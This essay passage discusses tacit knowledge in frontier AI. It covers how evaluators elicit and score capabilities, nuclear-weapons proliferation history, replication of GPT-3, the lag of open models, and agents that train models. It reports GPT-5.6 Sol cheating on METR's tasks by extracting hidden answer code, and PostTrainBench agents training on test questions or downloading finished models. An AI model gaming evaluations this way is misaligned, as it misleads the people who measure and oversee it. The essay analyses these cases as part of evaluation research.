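Even with a good harness, evaluators still have to decide how to score what the model does. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR tries to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

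METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
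|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The smallest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, and the largest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Each rule for scoring shortcuts has a fault. Counting an attempt that used a shortcut as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for this measure, so the resulting interval runs to more than five years of full-time work.

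METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Someone who had trained frontier models might not choose among them any better than METR did. The choice depends on what the score is for, and a reader who disagrees with METR can use one of the other figures. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the number of affected attempts may also depend on elicitation.

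METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This episode supports the argument about deference better than the ARC-AGI-3 case does, because METR has years of practice and knew exactly what was wrong with its measurement, but still had to rely partly on the developer's figures.

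### Writing the method down

METR's guidelines of March 2024 set out a procedure that other evaluators could follow:

1. Fine-tune the model for basic competence and give it the best available tools and harness.
2. Run it on a development set of tasks, read its failures and fix the most important causes.
3. Repeat this until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with every major kind of failure, or at least with the five biggest while new kinds keep appearing.
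4. Run the model on a separate test set. Correct the spurious failures there, but let the real ones stand.
5. Explain in a report why the model failed, and declare that no easy way of greatly improving its performance is known to the evaluators.

Separate test tasks show whether the improvements carry over to other tasks or only suit the ones the evaluators practised on. A third party can read the transcripts and check whether the evaluators classified the failures reasonably. The final declaration is harder to check because it concerns what the evaluators know. METR suggests asking another team to try to beat the score, which would expose an evaluator who was honest but not very good at elicitation. The guidelines also recommend trying the procedure on a familiar model first to see if it gives a sensible result.

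When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Two years later, in July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes still referred readers to METR's protocol, along with several other guides, for the special problems of testing agents, which it had left out of its own best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026).

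In its July 2025 protocol, UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The scientific part of its checklist includes choosing a baseline, running a pilot study and keeping test questions out of the material used to improve the method. Researchers report both positive and negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. For the more intuitive parts, UK AISI relies on "evolving norms" and a working group. This resembles how Collins thought a skill could spread through a community while still tacit.

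UK AISI also cites research that found gains from elicitation comparable to those from 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Like the older figures on prompt formatting, that estimate predates the current models. The recent ARC-AGI-3 results are more useful, but they concern games, and the gap could be much larger or smaller on a test of chemistry or hacking.

Evaluators have started to share software as well as advice. In June 2026 UK AISI released an engineering playbook and parts of the software behind its evaluations, adding to Inspect, its existing testing toolkit. These materials can help a new institute avoid some of the mistakes earlier evaluators made, but it will still have to judge whether a harness that suited last year's models works for current ones.

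### When outsiders do better

Outsiders have sometimes got better results from a model than its developer had published. The best example is Johan Land, an independent researcher who worked on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must infer a rule from them and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize announced in February 2026 that Land's system had scored 72.9% on puzzles he had not seen. The highest score for a developer's own system at the time was 54.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

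Land used models that anyone could pay for, and did not train them further. His system used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to generate up to 29 solutions to each puzzle. For a hard puzzle, the models worked from a text version of the grids in some attempts and from an image in others, and in the rest they wrote a program to transform the grid. GPT-5.2 then reviewed all the attempts and their reasoning in three separate runs, picking the two most promising answers in each. ARC Prize allows two guesses, so the system submitted the two grids with the most support.

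A majority vote would have been simpler, but Land found that the majority was often wrong on the hardest puzzles. On one puzzle, twelve attempts gave the same wrong grid, eight gave a different wrong grid, and only one was right. The judging runs picked the right one. Judging this way solved seven more of the 167 public test grids than a vote would have.

Some of what Land learned goes against common practice. Detailed instructions on how to reason made the models worse at the hardest puzzles, and he ended up with a very short prompt. Slightly distorted pictures of the grids worked better than exact ones, perhaps because exact pictures led the models to work square by square instead of looking for shapes. These findings would be hard to deduce from a model's documentation. Land learned them by trying things for several months, with help from AI in design and programming, and then wrote them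 down and released his code.

The comparison with OpenAI needs some care. Land combined models from three competing companies, which none of the companies had much reason to do. His system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much as the standard GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% for $1.90 on its highest listed setting. He also ran the test only once, so luck may have played some part. OpenAI could perhaps have built a similar system if it had wanted to make the effort.

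Another entry allows a cleaner comparison because it used a single model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% by itself. Poetiq, an outside company, reached 54.0% with the same model by having it refine its answers. A preview of Deep Think, Google's own enhanced version, scored 45.1% on the leaderboard that Land reproduces, at more than twice Poetiq's cost per puzzle.

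These leads didn't last. In the same month as Land's result, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a verified score of 84.6% for an updated version. Land had expected something like this, writing that newer models were already narrowing the gap at a fraction of the cost. Outsiders still experiment with harnesses, though. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone prize in its ARC-AGI-3 competition to Tufa Labs, whose system has a small open model write and run Python as it plays.

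The argument's third premise is partly right for elicitation, since people do seem to learn a good deal by doing the work. But the fourth premise is much weaker for elicitation than for training. One full run of Land's system on the public puzzles cost about $2,400. An academic department or a government institute can afford to practise at that price, and an evaluator who gets a setting wrong can change it and try again the same week.

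### Who knows most

Before a model's release, its developer almost certainly knows more than anyone else about how to elicit its abilities. The developer's engineers know how they trained the model, can fine-tune it as they like and have had more time to experiment with it. The ARC-AGI-3 case shows how much that background can matter, although even the developer did not see at first why its model was doing badly.

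Specialist evaluators know less about any one model, but they have seen many models from competing developers and read thousands of transcripts. They are probably best at telling whether a failure was caused by the model or by the test. But they start late and depend on what the developer gives them. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without these, even a competent evaluator might have got a lower score.

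Users get the model last but make by far the most attempts. Some months after release, a user such as Land may well have found the best method for a particular task. Nobody collects all this knowledge in one place, and much of it is unreliable. For example, ARC Prize does not verify entries on its community leaderboard by default. Users also work on what interests them, and anyone who discovers how to get dangerous help from a model has good reason not to publish the method.

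A regulator should therefore give a developer's account of its own model considerable weight at release, and less as other people gain experience with the model. The weight should also depend on what the developer stands to gain. METR warns evaluators to check that nobody has chosen which runs to repeat or exclude in order to lower the score. OpenAI had a strong reason to investigate an embarrassing result on a set of puzzles, but a developer has less reason to look for faults in the harness when a low score on a dangerous ability would allow it to release the model.

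## Whether outsiders can rebuild the knowledge

Johan Land taught himself elicitation in a few months on a modest budget. Training is far more expensive to practise, so the third premise matters more there. Under that premise, people can gain the unpublished know-how by doing the work or by working beside people who do it. If outsiders could learn only by working beside those people, the companies could decide who learned, because they choose whom to hire and let in. If a determined group can rebuild the knowledge by itself, the companies have only a head start, though catching up may be slow and expensive.

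Nuclear weapons are a good historical test because several governments tried to build them after another government had done so and wanted to keep the method secret.

### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the common view that the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. They accepted that textbook physics would survive, but argued that designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge would die with them, and anyone who later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it instead of copying it. They added that a ban on nuclear tests could erode the knowledge even if every country kept its weapons.

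"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi 1995) uses evidence from the first bomb project, interviews with American designers, and the countries that built bombs later. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the paper in full.

The physicists who founded the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium and enriched uranium, which was assigned to others. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, warned Edward Teller not to join because the rest would be easy. The first staffing plan, from late 1942, had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the growth came from engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. One of the worst setbacks, however, came simply from lacking a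 fact that anyone could write down once it had been measured. In 1944 the staff discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had tested, and they had to abandon a design.

By the late 1980s, American nuclear weapons designers had the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a prediction was "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. Knowing which parts of a program to trust took judgement. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers, and another thought it was closer to seventy.

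One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but gave up because it was "too dynamic". This is better evidence than most testimony about tacit knowledge, since he had both permission and good reason to write everything down. But his explanation fits the economists' view as well as Polanyi's, because the subject may have changed too quickly for him to finish a book, even if he could have put each part into words.

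Many of the designers also had an interest in the answer, because they opposed a test ban and a need for constant practice was an argument for more tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the few designers who supported a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of judgement. A more serious limitation is that the interviewees worked on highly refined weapons, close to the point where small changes make them fail. A cruder design tolerates more error, so its builders may need less judgement.

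### What the later programmes needed

The countries that followed the United States are the closest parallel to outsiders in AI. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for each:

| Country | Work began | First test | Contact with an earlier team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
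| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for them. When Yuli Khariton, who led the project, asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, someone asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

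Britain had people as well as information, since more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They helped to write a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare their country the same labour, but it did not. At the end of the war, planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. The British had also meant to copy the American bomb exactly but changed the design twice, partly for safety reasons.

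Pakistan reportedly received a complete and tested nuclear weapon design from China, but still took several years to master part of it. Iraq acquired foreign equipment, relevant computer programs and a large collection of published research, but lacked enough skilled staff to use them well. It had not succeeded when war stopped its programme in 1991, some fifteen years after the programme began.

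Even a second American nuclear weapons laboratory had trouble. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to the documents at Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed, and the first left the tower that had held the device still standing.

This record supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that documents are not enough, but it is evidence against the idea that someone who has the skill must teach it. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much contact with an earlier design team. Britain had such contact and took a year longer than the Soviet Union, although it had less money and material. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every foreign programme's first test worked, which they accept as evidence against a strong version of their view. Livermore's failures are also weaker evidence for that view than they seem, because its staff had deliberately avoided copying Los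 Alamos.

The dates are a poor measure of tacit knowledge because every one of these countries had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took far more people and money than the design did. Nobody knows how long the design would have taken if they had already had the material. Chips cause the same problem in AI, since a group that takes two years to catch up may have spent most of that time looking for computing power.

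### Slower, but not stopped

Dennis drew a more modest conclusion from much of the same history in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). A country that lacks the tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but will not have to give up. He calls this lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay matters to the intelligence analysts he was writing for because it gives diplomats time to act.

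Dennis also points out that the people who built the first bomb had no tacit knowledge of bombs. They did have tacit knowledge from neighbouring fields. Many American experimental physicists of the 1930s had grown up building amateur radios, so they could solder, read a circuit diagram and find a fault. An academic who has trained many small models likewise has practical skills that help in training a large one.

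His other examples support both sides. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often could not build one without a student from the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it, even though that laboratory had published many papers. In the early days of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to use that. This is Collins's turnkey route, but as in Iraq, a buyer still needs people who can work the equipment.

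MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their own argument in similar ways. Anyone who reinvents the bomb will know that it is possible, which the first builders did not, and that knowledge alone saves effort and keeps up morale. Reinventors could also draw on skills from nuclear power and the ordinary explosives industry. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to cut corners might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

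In the 1960s, the American Nth Country Experiment partly tested whether outsiders could rebuild expert knowledge. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how Livermore gave a few young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, access only to unclassified sources and asked them for a credible design. By 1967 they had produced one that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work, though nobody built it. When the physicists needed an experimental result, they described the experiment on paper and weapons experts told them what would have happened, which is help that a real newcomer would lack.

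No country has ever lost all of its skill in building nuclear weapons and tried to recover it, but the United States has lost part of it. Around 1989 it stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in one of its warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, few records remained and most of the experienced staff had left. According to an account Los Alamos published in 2009, the first new batches were faulty because modern cleaning methods removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original process had depended on that impurity, but its operators had not known this. It is a clear example of what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge, and the engineers found the cause by investigating, without an explanation from the old staff.

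The test ban has so far done less damage than MacKenzie and Spinardi feared. Gusterson (2005) describes the laboratories trying to train new scientists to look after devices that they can never test. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that the laboratories recruited a new generation with the help of supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately rests on expert judgement. Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke (2012) also stress how weapons scientists rebuilt their credibility on new foundations when testing ended. So some judgement can survive, and pass to new people, when nobody performs the full-scale activity. Later writing on disarmament has accordingly given tacit knowledge a smaller part. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) lists its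 erosion alongside changes in materials, institutions and the way people talk about the weapons.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the model. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, examines how other groups caught up. The report is now dated, but it remains one of the few attempts to explain what held those groups back.

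Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Meta was the first group to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, and its OPT-175B appeared 23 months after the original. EleutherAI, an independent collective, had also tried, but its largest model reached only 20 billion parameters.

The 23 months probably overstate the difficulty, because few groups were trying to make an exact equivalent. Cottier thinks that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but had not realized how useful such a model would be or how predictably scaling up would improve results. The GPT-3 paper showed them both, much as the first atomic explosions had shown other governments that a bomb was worth attempting.

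For everyone else, Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise in machine learning and engineering as the second. His estimates of what the two models took are:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

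Much of the fall in cost comes from better chips, and some of the rest comes from published methods and software. OPT, BLOOM and several other models were built using NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, a free program for training a model across many chips. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, said that a high-school student with Megatron-LM and enough money could have done the same.

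Cottier also asked how far money could replace skill. He estimated that a team with about $2 million for compute would have needed the kind of talent and hardware then found only in the top three to seven laboratories, while a team with about $10 million could have managed with about four people who had two years of full-time experience between them in training models of at least a billion parameters, because it could afford to use chips inefficiently and fail a few times.

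These figures are one researcher's rough estimates, and his range for the larger budget is $3 million to $30 million. They do not cover what a newcomer would need to match a 2026 model. But they estimate the cost of inexperience in dollars, which most discussions of tacit knowledge leave out. If an extra $8 million can replace an elite team, the team's know-how was valuable, but others could acquire it by making mistakes.

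### Newcomers since GPT-3

DeepSeek, the most famous newcomer, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that already owned thousands of chips. It released its V3 model in December 2024. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes a training run with no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks. Less than three years earlier, Meta's engineers had restarted the OPT run dozens of times, despite having far better-known colleagues.

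In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had a US affiliation. Most of the team therefore cannot have learned by working at an American frontier developer. This doesn't rule out contact with people who had the knowledge, because affiliation records don't show who talked to whom, and in the sapphire case one visitor was enough. DeepSeek had also practised on a series of earlier models. The much-quoted figure of $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

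Other newcomers have smaller budgets, closer to what regulators and academics could manage. BLOOM, the open model that Hugging Face coordinated in 2022, was trained on a French public supercomputer with a compute grant worth about €3 million. Its engineers had help from NVIDIA and Microsoft staff who had written the training software, so they did not learn from documents alone. Cottier counts BLOOM as similar to GPT-3 but not a replica.

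Marin started at Stanford and launched publicly in 2025 as what it calls an open laboratory, where people propose experiments in public and failed experiments stay public. Google supplied the chips for the early models through a programme for researchers. Marin's first 8-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on most of the tests the team ran.

The Swiss went further in September 2025 with Apertus, which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the national supercomputing centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for compute, that is

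6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, or nearly two-thirds of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The developers published the data recipe, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. Apertus did well among fully open models but was well behind the best commercial ones. OpenAI had released GPT-5 the month before, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for that model, about ten times as many.

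Public institutions can therefore train a large model competently without being frontier developers, but they need experts to do it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open projects, found that the complexity of pre-training limits useful contributions to small groups of experts, especially in regions with few AI specialists. A country that wants its own model like Apertus has to recruit or train such a group.

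### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5.

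The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some other measures show a longer gap. On a furniture assembly test in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that test scores can overstate the gap, because a company that hosts somebody else's open model may run it badly and so lower its score. The remaining gap may matter less to users than it did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the latest open models could do many of the coding tasks that had generated Anthropic's revenue.

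Four months sounds like strong evidence that outsiders can rebuild whatever the leaders know. It is weaker than that, for several reasons.

A model's benchmark score measures its abilities but is weak evidence of what its makers understand. Followers can start from recipes that DeepSeek, Qwen and others have published, and may reach the same score without ever discovering the methods the leaders used.

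Companies behind the leaders may also train on the leaders' outputs. This is called distillation, and it teaches one model to imitate the answers of a better one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. A company that distils gets some of the ability without the know-how that produced it. It could stay only a few months behind the leaders for years and still be unable to overtake them.

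The lag is also measured between release dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so the gap in knowledge between the two groups of engineers could be much longer than four months. Most of these followers are companies with thousands of chips and years of practice, so Moonshot's ability to keep up is weak evidence that a ministry could.

The lag does rule out an extreme version of the third premise, in which frontier know-how passes only from person to person inside a few American companies. If that were so, rivals could hardly reach similar scores within months, and copying outputs seems unlikely to account for all of their progress. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open model from January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in training, under a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, so Moonshot knew how to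 train efficiently.

### Secrecy, cost or skill

The three-remedy test is whether records, money or practice would let an outsider do the task. On the evidence so far, money would remove the largest part of the barrier, and records would remove much of the rest. The need for practice seems mainly to delay outsiders, though nobody can measure how much it adds to the barrier at the frontier.

The argument that cost is the barrier rests on cases where someone else covered it. France and Switzerland each lent a supercomputer, and Google gave chips to Marin. In each case, a group outside the leading companies trained a large model and mostly solved its problems as they arose. Without such help, academics train much smaller models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson calculated in 2023 that industry's models were 29 times larger on average than academic ones in 2021. *The Concentration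 of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that academics can be formally free to investigate the largest models but lack the means.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from its developer's own methods. They took 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. If *y* is the share of questions a model gets right and *C* its training compute, they fitted

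ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + *period* + *developer* + *remainder*

where *a* is a constant, *period* captures progress that everyone shares, *developer* captures any lasting advantage of one company, and *remainder* is whatever is peculiar to the model. With ten times the compute, a model that scored 50% would score about 69%.

Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance and the developer explained about 14%. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90%. The developer mattered more for small models. To match their performance, a typical small developer would need about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek.

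A company's "secret sauce" in this sense includes secrets, good data and engineering skill, and the regression cannot separate them. The advantage may not be the company's own. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by bigger models, which could account for much of their advantage. The variation inside companies is more informative. Even after allowing for the developer and the date, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Some of that gap must reflect models built for different purposes, but if experience made a company's engineers reliably good at training models, we would expect its results to vary less.

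The finding about compute is biased in favour of sceptics of tacit knowledge, because the 809 models are all ones that somebody finished and released. Teams that had the chips but could not keep a run stable are missing. Skill at running a huge cluster therefore shows up as an effect of compute, because only teams with that skill could use that much compute successfully.

AI companies have become more secretive about how they train their models. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, its data mixture and many of its settings. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* quotes an employee of the non-profit Ai2 as saying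 that companies treat pre-training and post-training as "a very closely guarded secret".

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in October 2023, rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to about 41 in December 2025. The questions changed between editions, so stricter marking may explain part of the fall. Many of the questions cover things a company could explain in a page or two, such as its data sources or the amount of compute it used, so a low score is a sign of secrecy and not evidence about tacit knowledge either way.

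High pay is the evidence people most often give for tacit knowledge, since it is hard to see why a company would pay so much for a person if documents were enough. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. We can't tell from the size of the offer whether Meta wanted his skill, the secrets he would bring, or his old employer to lose him. The offer should also be compared with Meta's spending on chips, which is much larger.

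Court cases are clearer evidence of secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. He had copied thousands of pages of documents. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain source code and other confidential information, which OpenAI denied. To win a trade secret suit, a company has to identify the secret, so it can hardly rely on a skill that nobody can describe. Employees can legally take truly tacit knowledge with them when they leave, because the law generally lets them keep their ordinary skills. California, where many of the developers are based, also refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements.

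Meta comes closest to a test of what barriers remain when cost is no obstacle. It had enormous numbers of chips, a decade of research and years of experience with large runs, and it could read everything its rivals published. Its Llama 4 models still disappointed many users in April 2025. That summer it hired heavily from OpenAI, Google and others, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before. Meta seems to have needed something beyond money and published research, and the new staff may have supplied it. But Meta also reorganised its research and spent a great deal more in the same months, and only the people involved could say how much of the recruits' knowledge could have been written down.

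## Whether AI systems will carry the knowledge to outsiders

Meta could hire people who already had the know-how. Few regulators or universities can compete for such staff, but any of them can rent an AI agent, a language model that works through a long task by writing code, running it and checking the results. If an agent can train models for them, it may be a turnkey method like the ready-made TEA laser, and outsiders would need less skill themselves. But frontier developers own the best agents and the records that agents could learn more from, so agents could also extend their lead.

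### Agents that train models

The most useful public test concerns post-training. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents a base model, a benchmark to improve its score on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 processor. They supplied no training data, code or settings, so each agent had to work out its own recipe. They used four small base models, including SmolLM3, and seven benchmarks. To combine the benchmarks into one score, they weighted each in proportion to

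*w* = 1 / (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

where *s*₁ is the score of the version that the model's own developer had post-trained and *s*₀ the score of the base model. The developers' post-training had added 27.7 points on a hard science test and 83.5 on a test of using software tools, so the science test counts about three times as much.

| System | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent (September 2025) | 9.9% |
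| Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent (February 2026) | 23.2% |
| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 closed about 5.5% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions, and Opus 4.6, released five months later, closed 36%. That is fast progress, but showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, did nearly as well as the best agent.

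Agents did much better on narrow targets. One raised SmolLM3's score on the tool-use test to 91%, above the 84% of Hugging Face's own version. Hugging Face wanted a model that could do many things, while the agent only had to improve performance on one test, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent is the better engineer. An evaluator with access to a model's parameters could still use such an agent for the basic fine-tuning that METR recommends.

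The work is also cheap. In one case, Opus 4.5 trained a Google model to write short Python programs. It started with about 200,000 examples and ran out of time. It then cut them to 20,000, fixed a missing file, and finished with a second, slightly larger run. The score rose from 0% to 37.3% for $4.62 in model fees and at most $30 in processor time. A newcomer could read the log and see every decision.

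An outsider would have to read an agent's work carefully, because some agents have cheated. Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for cheating, and caught agents training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of making one. Someone who had never trained a model might have accepted the score without checking how the agent got it.

Researchers have since tried newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares these agents with systems such as AutoTrainess, whose designers built human expertise about training into the agent's tools. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes AutoTrainess's explicit workflows for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation, which codify knowledge in the ordinary way but are written for an agent to read.

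In other tests, agents try to make training faster. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. In 2025 Bingchen Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code behind one record and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. The agents struggled even when they were given a written description of the improvement. By May 2026 the company Prime Intellect had reported that its agents beat a human baseline in the speedrun, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a survey of such tests by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). The two tasks were different, so comparing the results doesn't give a rate of progress.

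Anthropic has given several of its models the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small language model. It reports a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own products, and changes that speed up a small program may not help a run on thousands of chips. The task also suits agents well because they can try a change, time it and try again. They can't get that feedback when choosing a data mixture for a run that is too expensive to repeat.

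### Putting experts' skill into words

An AI agent can do a job without teaching anyone how to do it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a language model could write down a skill that experts could not fully describe. The skill was replying to a child who has made a mistake in arithmetic. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o real tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given, and it wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. They compared these with steps that an earlier team had drawn up by interviewing expert tutors.

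They then gave people who had never tutored mathematics one of the two sets of steps, or neither, and asked each person to reply to five mistakes. The final sample was 456 people. Those who received the steps that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations came closer to the experts' standard than those who received the experts' own account. The improvement was mostly in how they communicated their replies.

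This is direct evidence that people can sometimes put a skill into writing without the expert's help. But GPT-4o also scored the replies, and it may give higher scores to replies that follow its own advice, though the researchers did compare its scores with those of eight experienced tutors. Tutoring is also an easy case because the whole performance is in the text, whereas an engineer who distrusts a checkpoint may be relying on a plot she glanced at and never saved.

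Applying the method to model training would require many records of what expert engineers did where novices would have acted differently. The public logbooks contain some of these records, but most are in the developers' files. If a machine can extract tacit knowledge from such records, then keeping them secret protects that knowledge, and a company that released them would also reveal knowledge it had never written down.

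### Two research papers written by agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested how an agent does research without a benchmark score to improve. They gave it the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was whether people can control a model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data has become unreliable because the data has changed. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, rented processors, and $3,000 for its own running costs. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

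They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, however. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would run into errors they could not resolve.

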